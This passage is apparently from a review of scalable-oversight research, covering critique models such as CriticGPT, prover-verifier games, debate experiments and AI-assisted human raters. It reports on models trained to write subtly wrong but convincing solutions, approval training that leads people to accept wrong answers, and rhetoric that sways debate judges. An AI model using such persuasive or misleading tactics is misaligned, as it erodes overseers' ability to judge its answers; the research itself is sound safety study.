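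The estimates led to better choices of summary than the critiques did, and the gap showed no sign of closing with larger models. The same was true for a kind of logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues expected the gap to be hardest to close on difficult, realistic tasks.

A model could show this gap without withholding a specific criticism. It might predict that a summary is flawed because the style matches that of a contractor who often makes mistakes, without being able to locate the flaw. A supervisor could still use such a prediction to decide which answers to check more carefully, but would have to find the flaw without help.

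### Critiques of computer code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model, to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They used reinforcement learning, which required people to rank critiques. Ranking is hard when the rater doesn't know what is wrong with the code, so contractors first added a subtle bug and wrote a description of it. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one problem that a good critique should mention.

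The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then trained the critic against it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. To produce a final critique, CriticGPT generates 28 candidates and picks the one with the highest value of

reward model score + *m* × number of passages criticised

Raising *m* produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more *nitpicks* (trivial complaints) and invented bugs.

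CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience programming in Python, and they spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the software libraries the code used. McAleese and colleagues thought other people could probably beat the models, but these contractors were typical of those who supplied ChatGPT's training data.

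The results for naturally occurring bugs are less clear. McAleese and colleagues report in their abstract that contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but OpenAI gave the same figure on its website for how often CriticGPT's critiques were preferred to ChatGPT's.

Reviewers who started from a CriticGPT draft wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone, and their critiques won 60% of comparisons, according to The Decoder. Their critiques were no more thorough than those CriticGPT wrote alone. The reviewers often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing bad criticisms. Unassisted people produced the fewest nitpicks and invented bugs, followed by people with CriticGPT, then CriticGPT alone, then ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that CriticGPT's rate was "still quite high".

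They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating. The figures aren't directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

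McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on ratings from assisted reviewers produces a better model. They assumed catching more bugs would help, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent new biases into the ratings, which might make training worse.

### Newer critics

Several later projects trained critics without asking people to rank critiques. One reason is that people often disagree about which critique is better. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), three PhD students compared critiques, and pairs of students agreed only 58.5% to 63% of the time. They agreed 73.5% to 79.5% of the time when they compared answers that a model had revised using those critiques.

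*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore rewards a critic when another model uses its critique to revise a program and the new program works when run. *Critique-RL* (2025) also measures how well another model revises its answers. On a set of mathematics problems, training raised a small critic's accuracy in judging whether answers were right from 66.5% to 82.8%, but the share of correct answers after revision rose only from 44.2% to 48.6%. As in the summarisation experiments, recognising a wrong answer was easier than writing a helpful critique, although here the result also depends on how capable the revising model is.

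A critique that helps a model fix its answer may not help a person judge one. *EnGRICH* (2026) instead trains a reward model on critiques written by people. To test its critiques, GPT-5.5 turns the human feedback on a pair of answers into a checklist and matches the generated critique's points to it. The score is

*F*₁ = 2*M* / (*a* + *h*)

where *M* measures how well the points match, *a* is the number of points in the generated critique and *h* is the number on the human checklist. If a model makes six points and three fully match a four-item checklist, it scores 0.6. If it then adds two genuine flaws that the person missed, its score falls to 0.5. The measure shows whether a critic notices what people notice, but oversight also needs critics that notice what people miss.

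OpenAI now routinely uses a model to review code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems produce more code than people can thoroughly check. Their reviewer can search a project's whole codebase and run code. They designed it to avoid false alarms, even if it missed some bugs, so that developers would keep trusting it. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025), who also worked on GopherCite and CriticGPT, said that the model reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's own code and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), developers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

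These figures show that developers find the reviewer useful, but they are weak evidence that its comments are correct, because a developer who trusts the reviewer too much will also act on its mistakes. Trębacz named both this over-reliance and models learning to game the checks as risks.

Critiques may also be a substitute for debate that requires less computation. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a single critique provided most of the benefit of a full debate when weaker models were the judges.

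### Solutions a weaker reader can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make the solution itself easier to check. They first trained an OpenAI model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became good at the problems, but it wrote longer solutions, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

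The researchers then had the model, called the *prover*, play a game against a much smaller *verifier* that scored how likely a solution was to be correct. They told the prover to write either a correct solution (the "helpful" role) or a wrong one (the "sneaky" role), and in both roles the solution had to convince the verifier. The prover wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward for each depended on how far its score was above or below their average.

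| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the misleading role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, scores *v* above average | +*v* | −*v* |
| Wrong, scores *v* above average | −*v* | +*v* |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

At the start of each round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on correct and wrong solutions, including those from earlier rounds, so that it learned to resist tricks that had worked before. They then trained a fresh prover against it. Ideally, the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions (*completeness*), while no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted (*soundness*). Kirchner and colleagues proved that both properties hold when the game is in equilibrium, but practical training only approximates this equilibrium.

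The misleading solutions became subtler. An early one gave the sum of 45 and 90 as 110. A later one was for a problem in which two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. Its steps were clear and in a sensible order, but it gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raised the number of gallons to buy from three to four, and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100.

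To test whether people could judge the solutions too, the researchers recruited 75 contractors, excluded four whose accuracy was no better than chance, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. The contractors saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions and had 45 seconds for each. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were only about as easy to judge as those of the model before this training, but they were correct much more often. The game therefore prevented the loss of readability that came from rewarding correct answers alone.

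The evidence about deliberately misleading solutions is weaker, because it comes from a pilot with ten people, who had a minute for each solution and became less accurate in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed". If the result is right, people and the small verifier miss similar mistakes. This would help explain why solutions written for the verifier were also easier for people to check, but it would also mean that training a model to fool the verifier teaches it to fool people.

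Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, the prover wrote repetitive nonsense, and with an equal amount, its answers were good but hard to read. Different training settings might have fixed these problems, but if the result holds more generally, a reader can be too weak for this kind of training to help.

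### The cost in accuracy

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the helpful prover was less accurate because it had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its solution for readers.

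Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They trained a solver for accuracy, left it fixed, and trained a *translator* to turn its work into a solution that a verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained with a version of the original game. This shows that a rewritten solution can keep the original answer. The translated solutions also seemed shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

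A translator also has to explain the solver's wrong answers. In Kim and Lee's theory, it then tries to persuade the verifier of a false answer, just as a misleading prover would. Their proof shows that the verifier rejects every wrong answer in equilibrium, but no real verifier can guarantee this. Because the solver and translator are separate, a clear solution also may not reflect how the solver reached its answer.

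### When approval is the reward

Rewarding explanations that a rater, reward model or verifier approves of can make wrong answers more convincing. Kirchner and colleagues showed this when they removed the prover's roles and rewarded it only for the verifier's score. The prover learned to write wrong answers that the verifier scored highly, and the researchers stopped each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on these failures generally delayed the drop in accuracy, and some larger verifiers eventually prevented it for the length of the experiment. But in the same flawed pilot, people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions.

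The problem also occurs when models are trained for human approval. Wen and colleagues found that this ordinary training led people to accept more wrong answers. Researchers may not be able to detect this by examining a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried one such method, which had almost perfectly identified models deliberately trained to write flawed code under certain conditions, but it did no better than chance on models that had become misleading through ordinary training.

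A critic trained to win raters' approval could mislead people by inventing flaws in good answers or overlooking flaws in bad ones. Saunders and colleagues warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look exactly like a sound critique of a bad one. If raters can't tell the two apart, training will reward both.

One defence is to base part of the reward on something the model can't change by being persuasive. CriticGPT's contractors knew about the bug they had planted, and Kirchner and colleagues had an answer key for every maths problem. Both safeguards require someone to already know the correct answer. Planted bugs were more severe and harder to find than the natural bugs that people had caught, so a critic that finds them may still miss other kinds. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained on problems with known answers would also write readable solutions to other problems,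 but they used only one dataset and didn't test this.

Both OpenAI teams suggested having models insert the errors used to train critics. The misleading prover could do this for maths, since it already writes subtly wrong solutions. Models could supply far more examples than paid contractors, and perhaps more realistic ones, but researchers would still need a reliable way to confirm that each inserted error was a real error.

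## Experiments with people judging debates between models

Debate is meant to keep models from winning approval with convincing wrong answers. The first evidence with models came in 2023, when Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of human experts and found that judges did no better with two debaters than with one consultant. Three later studies found that debates between models made people more accurate. A fourth found that verdicts also depend on how a debater presents the case, whether or not the debater is right.

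### Debates about a hidden story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also used the QuALITY reading questions. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, read a science fiction story and argued for different answers, while the judge saw only what they wrote. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round, and a consultant could write up to 300.

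The debater model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. This imitates training the debater for approval without changing the model.

Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. They did not select for accuracy because a real supervisor would have no answer key. On 47 questions, the judges were right 88% of the time with debates and 78% with consultancies. On a separate set of 24 questions, people with no help were right 60% of the time.

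Judges did equally well whether they could comment between rounds or only read the finished debate. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges could ask questions and end the debate whenever they liked. The debates between models had a fixed length and often a silent judge but still beat consultancy, so neither option seems essential to debate's advantage.

The team read every session that ended in a wrong verdict. In 67% of these debates, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. In 74% of these consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues saw much the same weaknesses in people.

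To see what happens as debaters improve, the researchers held a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection and revision. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates, and each debater was rated by which opponents it beat, as in chess. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself. The judge chose the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive, but more persuasive consultants led it to make more mistakes. In debates, right answers were easier to defend than wrong ones, and this advantage grew with the debaters' skill.

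That result, which gave the paper its title, comes mainly from a model judge. The team also tested it with people, using two weaker debaters and 32 new questions. People were indeed less accurate with these debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo. However, model judges had rated one of the weaker debaters far above the other, while people did about equally well with both, so people and models evidently differ in what persuades them.

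Being persuasive also included quoting evidence, and the stronger debaters used more and longer genuine quotations. When Khan and colleagues tested a model judge, it did best with only the quotations, less well with both quotations and arguments, and worst with only the arguments. This matches what Parrish and colleagues found with human judges. Of 16 judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

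### Judges with strong opinions

Rahman and colleagues tested debate with judges who already had opinions about the topic, unlike judges answering questions about a story they haven't read. The judges assessed claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o and could cite relevant sources. Across 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, but it barely changed when they heard from a consultant instead.

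| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 56.0% | 15 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% | 5 points |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy, which uses a single adviser, made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics somewhat more accurate. The paper's summary presents debate as most helpful to people with mainstream views, which is true only of its advantage over consultancy. Among sceptics, the final gap between the two protocols was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2).

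Debate mostly helped mainstream judges keep answers that were already right. They abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debates, though still poor. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25.

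The debaters rarely appealed to emotion. Two models classified their arguments and found conflicting evidence in about two thirds of debates, but hardly any rapport-building or storytelling. However, nobody had trained these debaters to win, so they had no chance to learn which tricks persuade judges.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose subjects on which people would have weaker opinions. They picked ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. One pair has the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, and the false statement that the government funded research into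 such flights and lost interest after concluding they weren't viable. The team took the true statements from reliable sources but did not have experts check the pairs.

In the study, 507 people from Prolific each judged one session. They first chose the statement they believed and gave their confidence. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants questioned a consultant, also Claude Opus 4.5, instead of reading a debate.

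Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant increase (*p* = .028), and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Two other groups read a debate and answered again before discussing it, so their answers at that point repeat the main experiment.

| What people did | People | Right before | Right after | Changed to the right answer | Changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
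| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Read a debate, before talking with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Read a debate, before talking with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The main debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, while the consultancy group started at about that level, which made it easier for the debate group to improve. If people who knew nothing guessed twice, a group that happened to score 41% the first time would score about 50% the second time without having learned anything. The debate group's final score of 57.6%, with 92 people, is also not clearly better than guessing. It is nine points above the consultancy group's final score, but groups this small could easily differ by that much by chance.

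Comparing how often people changed their answers avoids the problem of the starting point, because someone guessing again at random is as likely to leave a right answer as a wrong one. After a debate, 35% of the people who had been wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who had been right. After a consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%. Debates therefore changed wrong answers at about three times the rate of right ones, while consultancies changed both at similar rates. At the debate group's rates, a group that started evenly split would have finished at about 62%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16.

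The two extra debate groups support a real but smaller effect. Neither group's gain was significant on its own after correction for the number of tests. But across all three groups, the share of the 324 people who answered correctly rose from 48% to 59%, with 58 people correcting a mistake and 25 giving up a correct answer. Chance would very rarely produce a difference this large. About ten percentage points is therefore a better estimate of debate's effect here than sixteen.

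Even so, many people stayed wrong. Carro and colleagues had also asked a general question about each subject, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. In the main debate group, people who began with the wrong general belief improved their accuracy on the specific question from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than guessing.

### Related questions, votes and discussion

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same subject. For example, someone who had read about the American ban might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second.

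This is very weak evidence of transfer. The test of whether 58.4% was better than guessing gave *p* = 1.0. The correction for multiple tests raises *p*-values and caps them at 1, so this result doesn't prove that nothing carried over, but it gives no statistical support for the claim that something did. Carro and colleagues rely instead on the similarity between this score and the main debate group's 57.6%. The margin of error on that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so it can't rule out a large loss. The second question may also have been easier than the first.

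Combining votes gave the largest improvements. After the experiment, the team sorted answers from people who had read the same debate into 72 sets of three. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of sets before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant (*p* = .028), but the analyses reuse answers from the three debate groups, so they don't independently confirm the main result. After the debate, weighting produced only two more correct verdicts than a simple majority (47 instead of 45).

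Voting cannot correct a mistake that most voters share, as the theory of juries predicts. The weighted vote after the debate was correct 86% of the time in groups where most members began with the right general belief, but only 44% of the time where most began with the wrong one. Khan and colleagues got much better results from pooling because their judges were mostly right to begin with. Combining up to six verdicts on a debate, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

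A supervisor could also use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to trust. In Khan's study, judges who had read a finished debate were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Confidence was a weaker signal in Carro's study, where people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time.

Discussing the debate in groups made people more confident but not more accurate. In one condition, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Among people who talked with two models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

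### Models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models. The results varied widely.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
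| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant, so the paper's title overstates the contrast. The five larger models were still right far more often after the debate than people were. Their training data probably included most of the facts, so a debate could raise their accuracy only a little but could lower it much more. Carro and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

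The small models also tended to favor the argument that came first. Each debate came in two versions, with the argument for the true statement first or second. Llama was right 83% of the time when that argument came first and 42% when it came second, so its judgments depended more on position than on content. Much of the small models' decline came from the versions in which the true argument was second.

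To give the models more room to change, the researchers instructed some to hold a true general belief and others a false one. On average these judges began close to 50%. Debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro (50.3% to 60.1%) and GPT-4o (53.8% to 60.9%), but not Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong reasons. A change of answer may show only which instruction the model gave more weight.

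Panels of models did no better as they grew from three judges to seven. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, whether or not the majority was right. Discussion did raise the accuracy of seven-judge panels with mixed models and personalities, from 58% to 64%. The study varied the models and personalities together, so it can't show which mattered.

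### Changing how one side presents its case

In ordinary debates it is hard to tell whether a judge responded to the evidence or to its presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, deliberately changed the presentation. Two models argued over who had committed the crime in a detective story that the judge had not read. One accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had been most inclined to blame. Both had to stick to the facts of the story.

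For each of four stories, the team made one plain debate and 16 altered ones. In every altered debate, one side used one of four rhetorical techniques that target known weaknesses in human judgement, such as a preference for longer answers. The correct side and the mistaken side used each technique equally often. The analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a bonus if they named the real culprit.

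Liu and colleagues called the two sides A and B and defined the effect of the rhetoric as

shift = ½ × [Pr(judge chooses A when A is altered) − Pr(judge chooses A when B is altered)]

Altering one side of a debate shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 (*p* = .002). If judges would otherwise have split evenly, the altered side would win about 59% of the verdicts. The estimate combines cases in which the altered side was right with cases in which it was wrong, so it doesn't measure whether the alterations led judges to make more errors. Estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant on its own, and the study was too small to show whether some techniques work better than others.

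Two features of the design probably made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. First, the researchers tested each altered debate on six model judges and rewrote it unless at least one judge moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of rhetoric chosen for its influence, not of rhetoric in general. This is less of a flaw if the worry is training, which would also reinforce whatever sways the judge.

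Second, the opponent could not respond to the change. The team rewrote only one side's arguments and rebuttal and left the other side's words as they were in the plain debate. In a real debate, an opponent could point out that a long speech had said very little or that a conclusion didn't follow. Debate relies on such replies, so the experiment shows that judges don't filter out the rhetoric by themselves, but not that an opponent would fail to expose it. One technique also added a supporting reason, so the comparison didn't test style alone.

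Few people noticed the rhetoric. After giving their verdicts, 30% correctly identified the altered side and 11% identified the technique. Of those who identified the side, 48% had chosen it, compared with 63% of the others. Noticing the rhetoric may have made it less persuasive, but people may also be quicker to call a side manipulative once they have decided against it.

Speaking order appeared to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could come from the stories as much as from the order. Judges were right only about half the time overall, which suggests that the cases were difficult and that presentation could have strongly affected their verdicts.

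### Better arguments or better rhetoric

The conclusions of the two 2026 papers are compatible. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared people who read different versions of one. Judges can learn something useful from a debate and also be swayed by its wording. For example, if a plain debate raised accuracy from 50% to 60% and rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 points, accuracy would be about 69% if only the honest side used the rhetoric. If only the dishonest side used it, accuracy would be about 51%, almost no better than without a debate.

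Developers would train both debaters, so both would presumably learn the same rhetorical techniques. The effects might then cancel out, but not necessarily, because a debater with the facts on its side needs rhetoric less, and because two skilled debaters could distract the judge from the evidence altogether. Liu and colleagues never altered both sides at once. Khan and colleagues selected both sides' arguments for persuasiveness and found that accuracy improved, but their judges could rely on verified quotations, and choosing the best of 16 drafts favors persuasiveness much less strongly than training would.

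It is also unknown whether training would produce such rhetoric. Liu and colleagues told their models which techniques to use. The evidence that models find misleading techniques by themselves comes from experiments with a single speaker, such as those by Wen and colleagues, where no opponent could object.

A study could separate the two explanations by varying arguments and rhetoric separately. Researchers would train debaters to win over human judges, then have another model rewrite every speech in plain, uniform prose that kept each claim and quotation. Some judges would read the original debates, some the plain versions, and some only a neutral list of the evidence both sides had cited. If judges did equally well with the original and plain versions, the gains from training would come from better arguments. If they did better with the plain versions, the rhetoric would be helping the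 wrong side. If they did just as well with the list, the arguing would have added nothing to the evidence.

Other judges would read debates in which only one side, honest or dishonest, kept its rhetoric, and the opponent had seen that rhetoric and could answer it. The researchers would need to swap the speaking order on every question and use many more than four stories. To have an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point difference between two groups, they would need about 600 people in each, which is more than Carro and colleagues had in their entire study.

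## Experiments with people using AI help to check AI answers

In *rater assistance*, a company can give its raters a single model that looks up evidence, suggests an answer or explains its reasoning, instead of staging a debate. CriticGPT similarly helped people review code by writing critiques. The main danger is *overreliance*, which means accepting a model's wrong answer that the person could have rejected.

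In a talk called *Scalable Oversight*, Google DeepMind researcher Sophie Bridgers said that raters may trust an assistant so much that they do worse on the questions it gets wrong than they would have done alone, or trust it too little and reject good advice. Her team had built a fact-checking assistant and was deciding how much of its work to show raters. The assistant could give a verdict or leave it out, show every search result or only selected evidence, or argue for each possible verdict as in a debate.

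### Evidence and verdicts in fact-checking

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which raters from Prolific judged whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. More careful raters had already labelled each of the 1,918 sentences. The AI assistant split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied out relevant quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the assistant's confidence.

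The assistant was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them raised this to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority of raters did better than the assistant, with 71.3% right compared with 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences and the assistant decide the rest gave 89.3% accuracy. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off partly because it worked best on these same sentences, so this figure is slightly inflated, but a range of other cut-offs also gave better results than the assistant alone.

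The next experiment tested whether the assistant could help people with the 280 sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. Ten groups, averaging 72 raters each, saw different parts of its output. The table shows six of these groups. "No clear change" means no statistically significant difference from raters without help.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the assistant was right | Accuracy where the assistant was wrong |
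|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse |
| The same, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse |
| Two reports with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

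Only the search results with quotations significantly improved raters' overall accuracy, which reached 73.3%. Reasoning and verdicts helped more when the assistant was right but misled people when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. A verdict with a confidence score and no reasoning also caused overreliance, though a verdict on its own did not do so significantly.

Quotations may have worked because the assistant can reach a wrong verdict from sound evidence. If it misreads a page it has quoted, a rater who reads the quotation can still reach the right conclusion. Raters also knew that the quotations came from the pages, although the pages could be wrong. The pair of opposing reports resembled the one-turn debates that Parrish and colleagues tested, which also gave no benefit beyond quotations. Raters may have ignored the reports.

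In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, and raters given the full report with verdicts and confidence were now less accurate than those given no help (*p* = .004).

Practice could also explain some of the gain in the study's best result. Combining the assistant with raters who saw quotations gave 91.3% accuracy, while combining it with unaided raters gave 89.3%. But the unaided ratings came from the first round, and the aided ones came from a later round that was open to people who had already taken part. When practised raters worked without help, the combination reached 90.3%.

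Human-AI teams don't usually do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments on such teams. Jain and colleagues cite it as finding that people struggle to add anything when the AI is better at the task, so they gave people only the sentences on which the AI was worse.

### Fewer corrections behind a steady average

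Rishub Jain also led the much larger study by Shi and colleagues, who collected 35,613 judgements from Prolific raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. For some items, raters judged whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Other items tested factual knowledge or reasoning. At least three people judged each item in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's answer.

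The study tested two kinds of help, both adapted from the earlier work by Xu and colleagues. For *ranked candidate answers*, Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote its three best answers with a short reason for each. Raters saw them in random order, without the model's ranking or confidence. Seeing alternatives was meant to help raters notice when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong.

In the other kind, *subtask delegation*, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about. The rater could edit these answers and answered the remaining questions. Gemini then either split the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

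Average accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But the error correction rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. The starting figures differ because Sonnet and Gemini got different questions wrong. The table converts the results to right answers per 1,000 questions, rounded to whole numbers.

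| Help, and the model it came from | Right where the model was right | Right where the model was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 498 of 653 | 127 of 347 | 625 |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 546 of 653 | 71 of 347 | 617 |
| None, compared with Gemini | 493 of 634 | 132 of 366 | 625 |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 565 of 634 | 80 of 366 | 645 |

With candidate answers, raters got 48 more questions right where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong, a net loss of eight. With subtasks, they got 72 more right where Sonnet was right and 52 fewer where it was wrong, a net gain of 20. Their average therefore improved with subtasks, even though they corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes.

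The lost corrections matter because people can improve on the model by correcting its errors. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the items, and unaided raters were right on another 12.7% that it got wrong. A selector that always chose the right answer when either the raters or the model had it would therefore score 78.0%, but only about 72% if the raters had used candidate answers.

Real selectors did not come close. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and rater-model pairing. Even with the best selection rule for each, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone, because the confidence scores were too poor a guide to which source was wrong. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence would be higher for the right one about 73% of the time, and agreement among the human raters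 would be higher for it 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Sonnet and Gemini tended to make the same mistakes, so combining their answers would have left less room for improvement than combining people's answers with either model's. A perfect selector between the two models would have scored 74.9% on the test questions, compared with 78% to 79% for a perfect selector between people and either model.

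Raters' choices help explain why they corrected fewer errors. In some cases, the answer Sonnet ranked highest was wrong but another of its candidates was right. Among raters who picked one of the candidates in these cases, only 11% chose the right one on a dataset about lying models, and 16% did on one about emotional intelligence. The raters didn't see the ranking, so the wrong answer, or the reason given for it, must have looked better to them.

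Subtask delegation often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the rater. People mostly reviewed the model's work, although the method was meant to draw on their own knowledge. Both kinds of help also made raters more lenient towards AI agents. Unaided groups correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for groups given candidate answers and 84.9% for groups given subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans improved with help.

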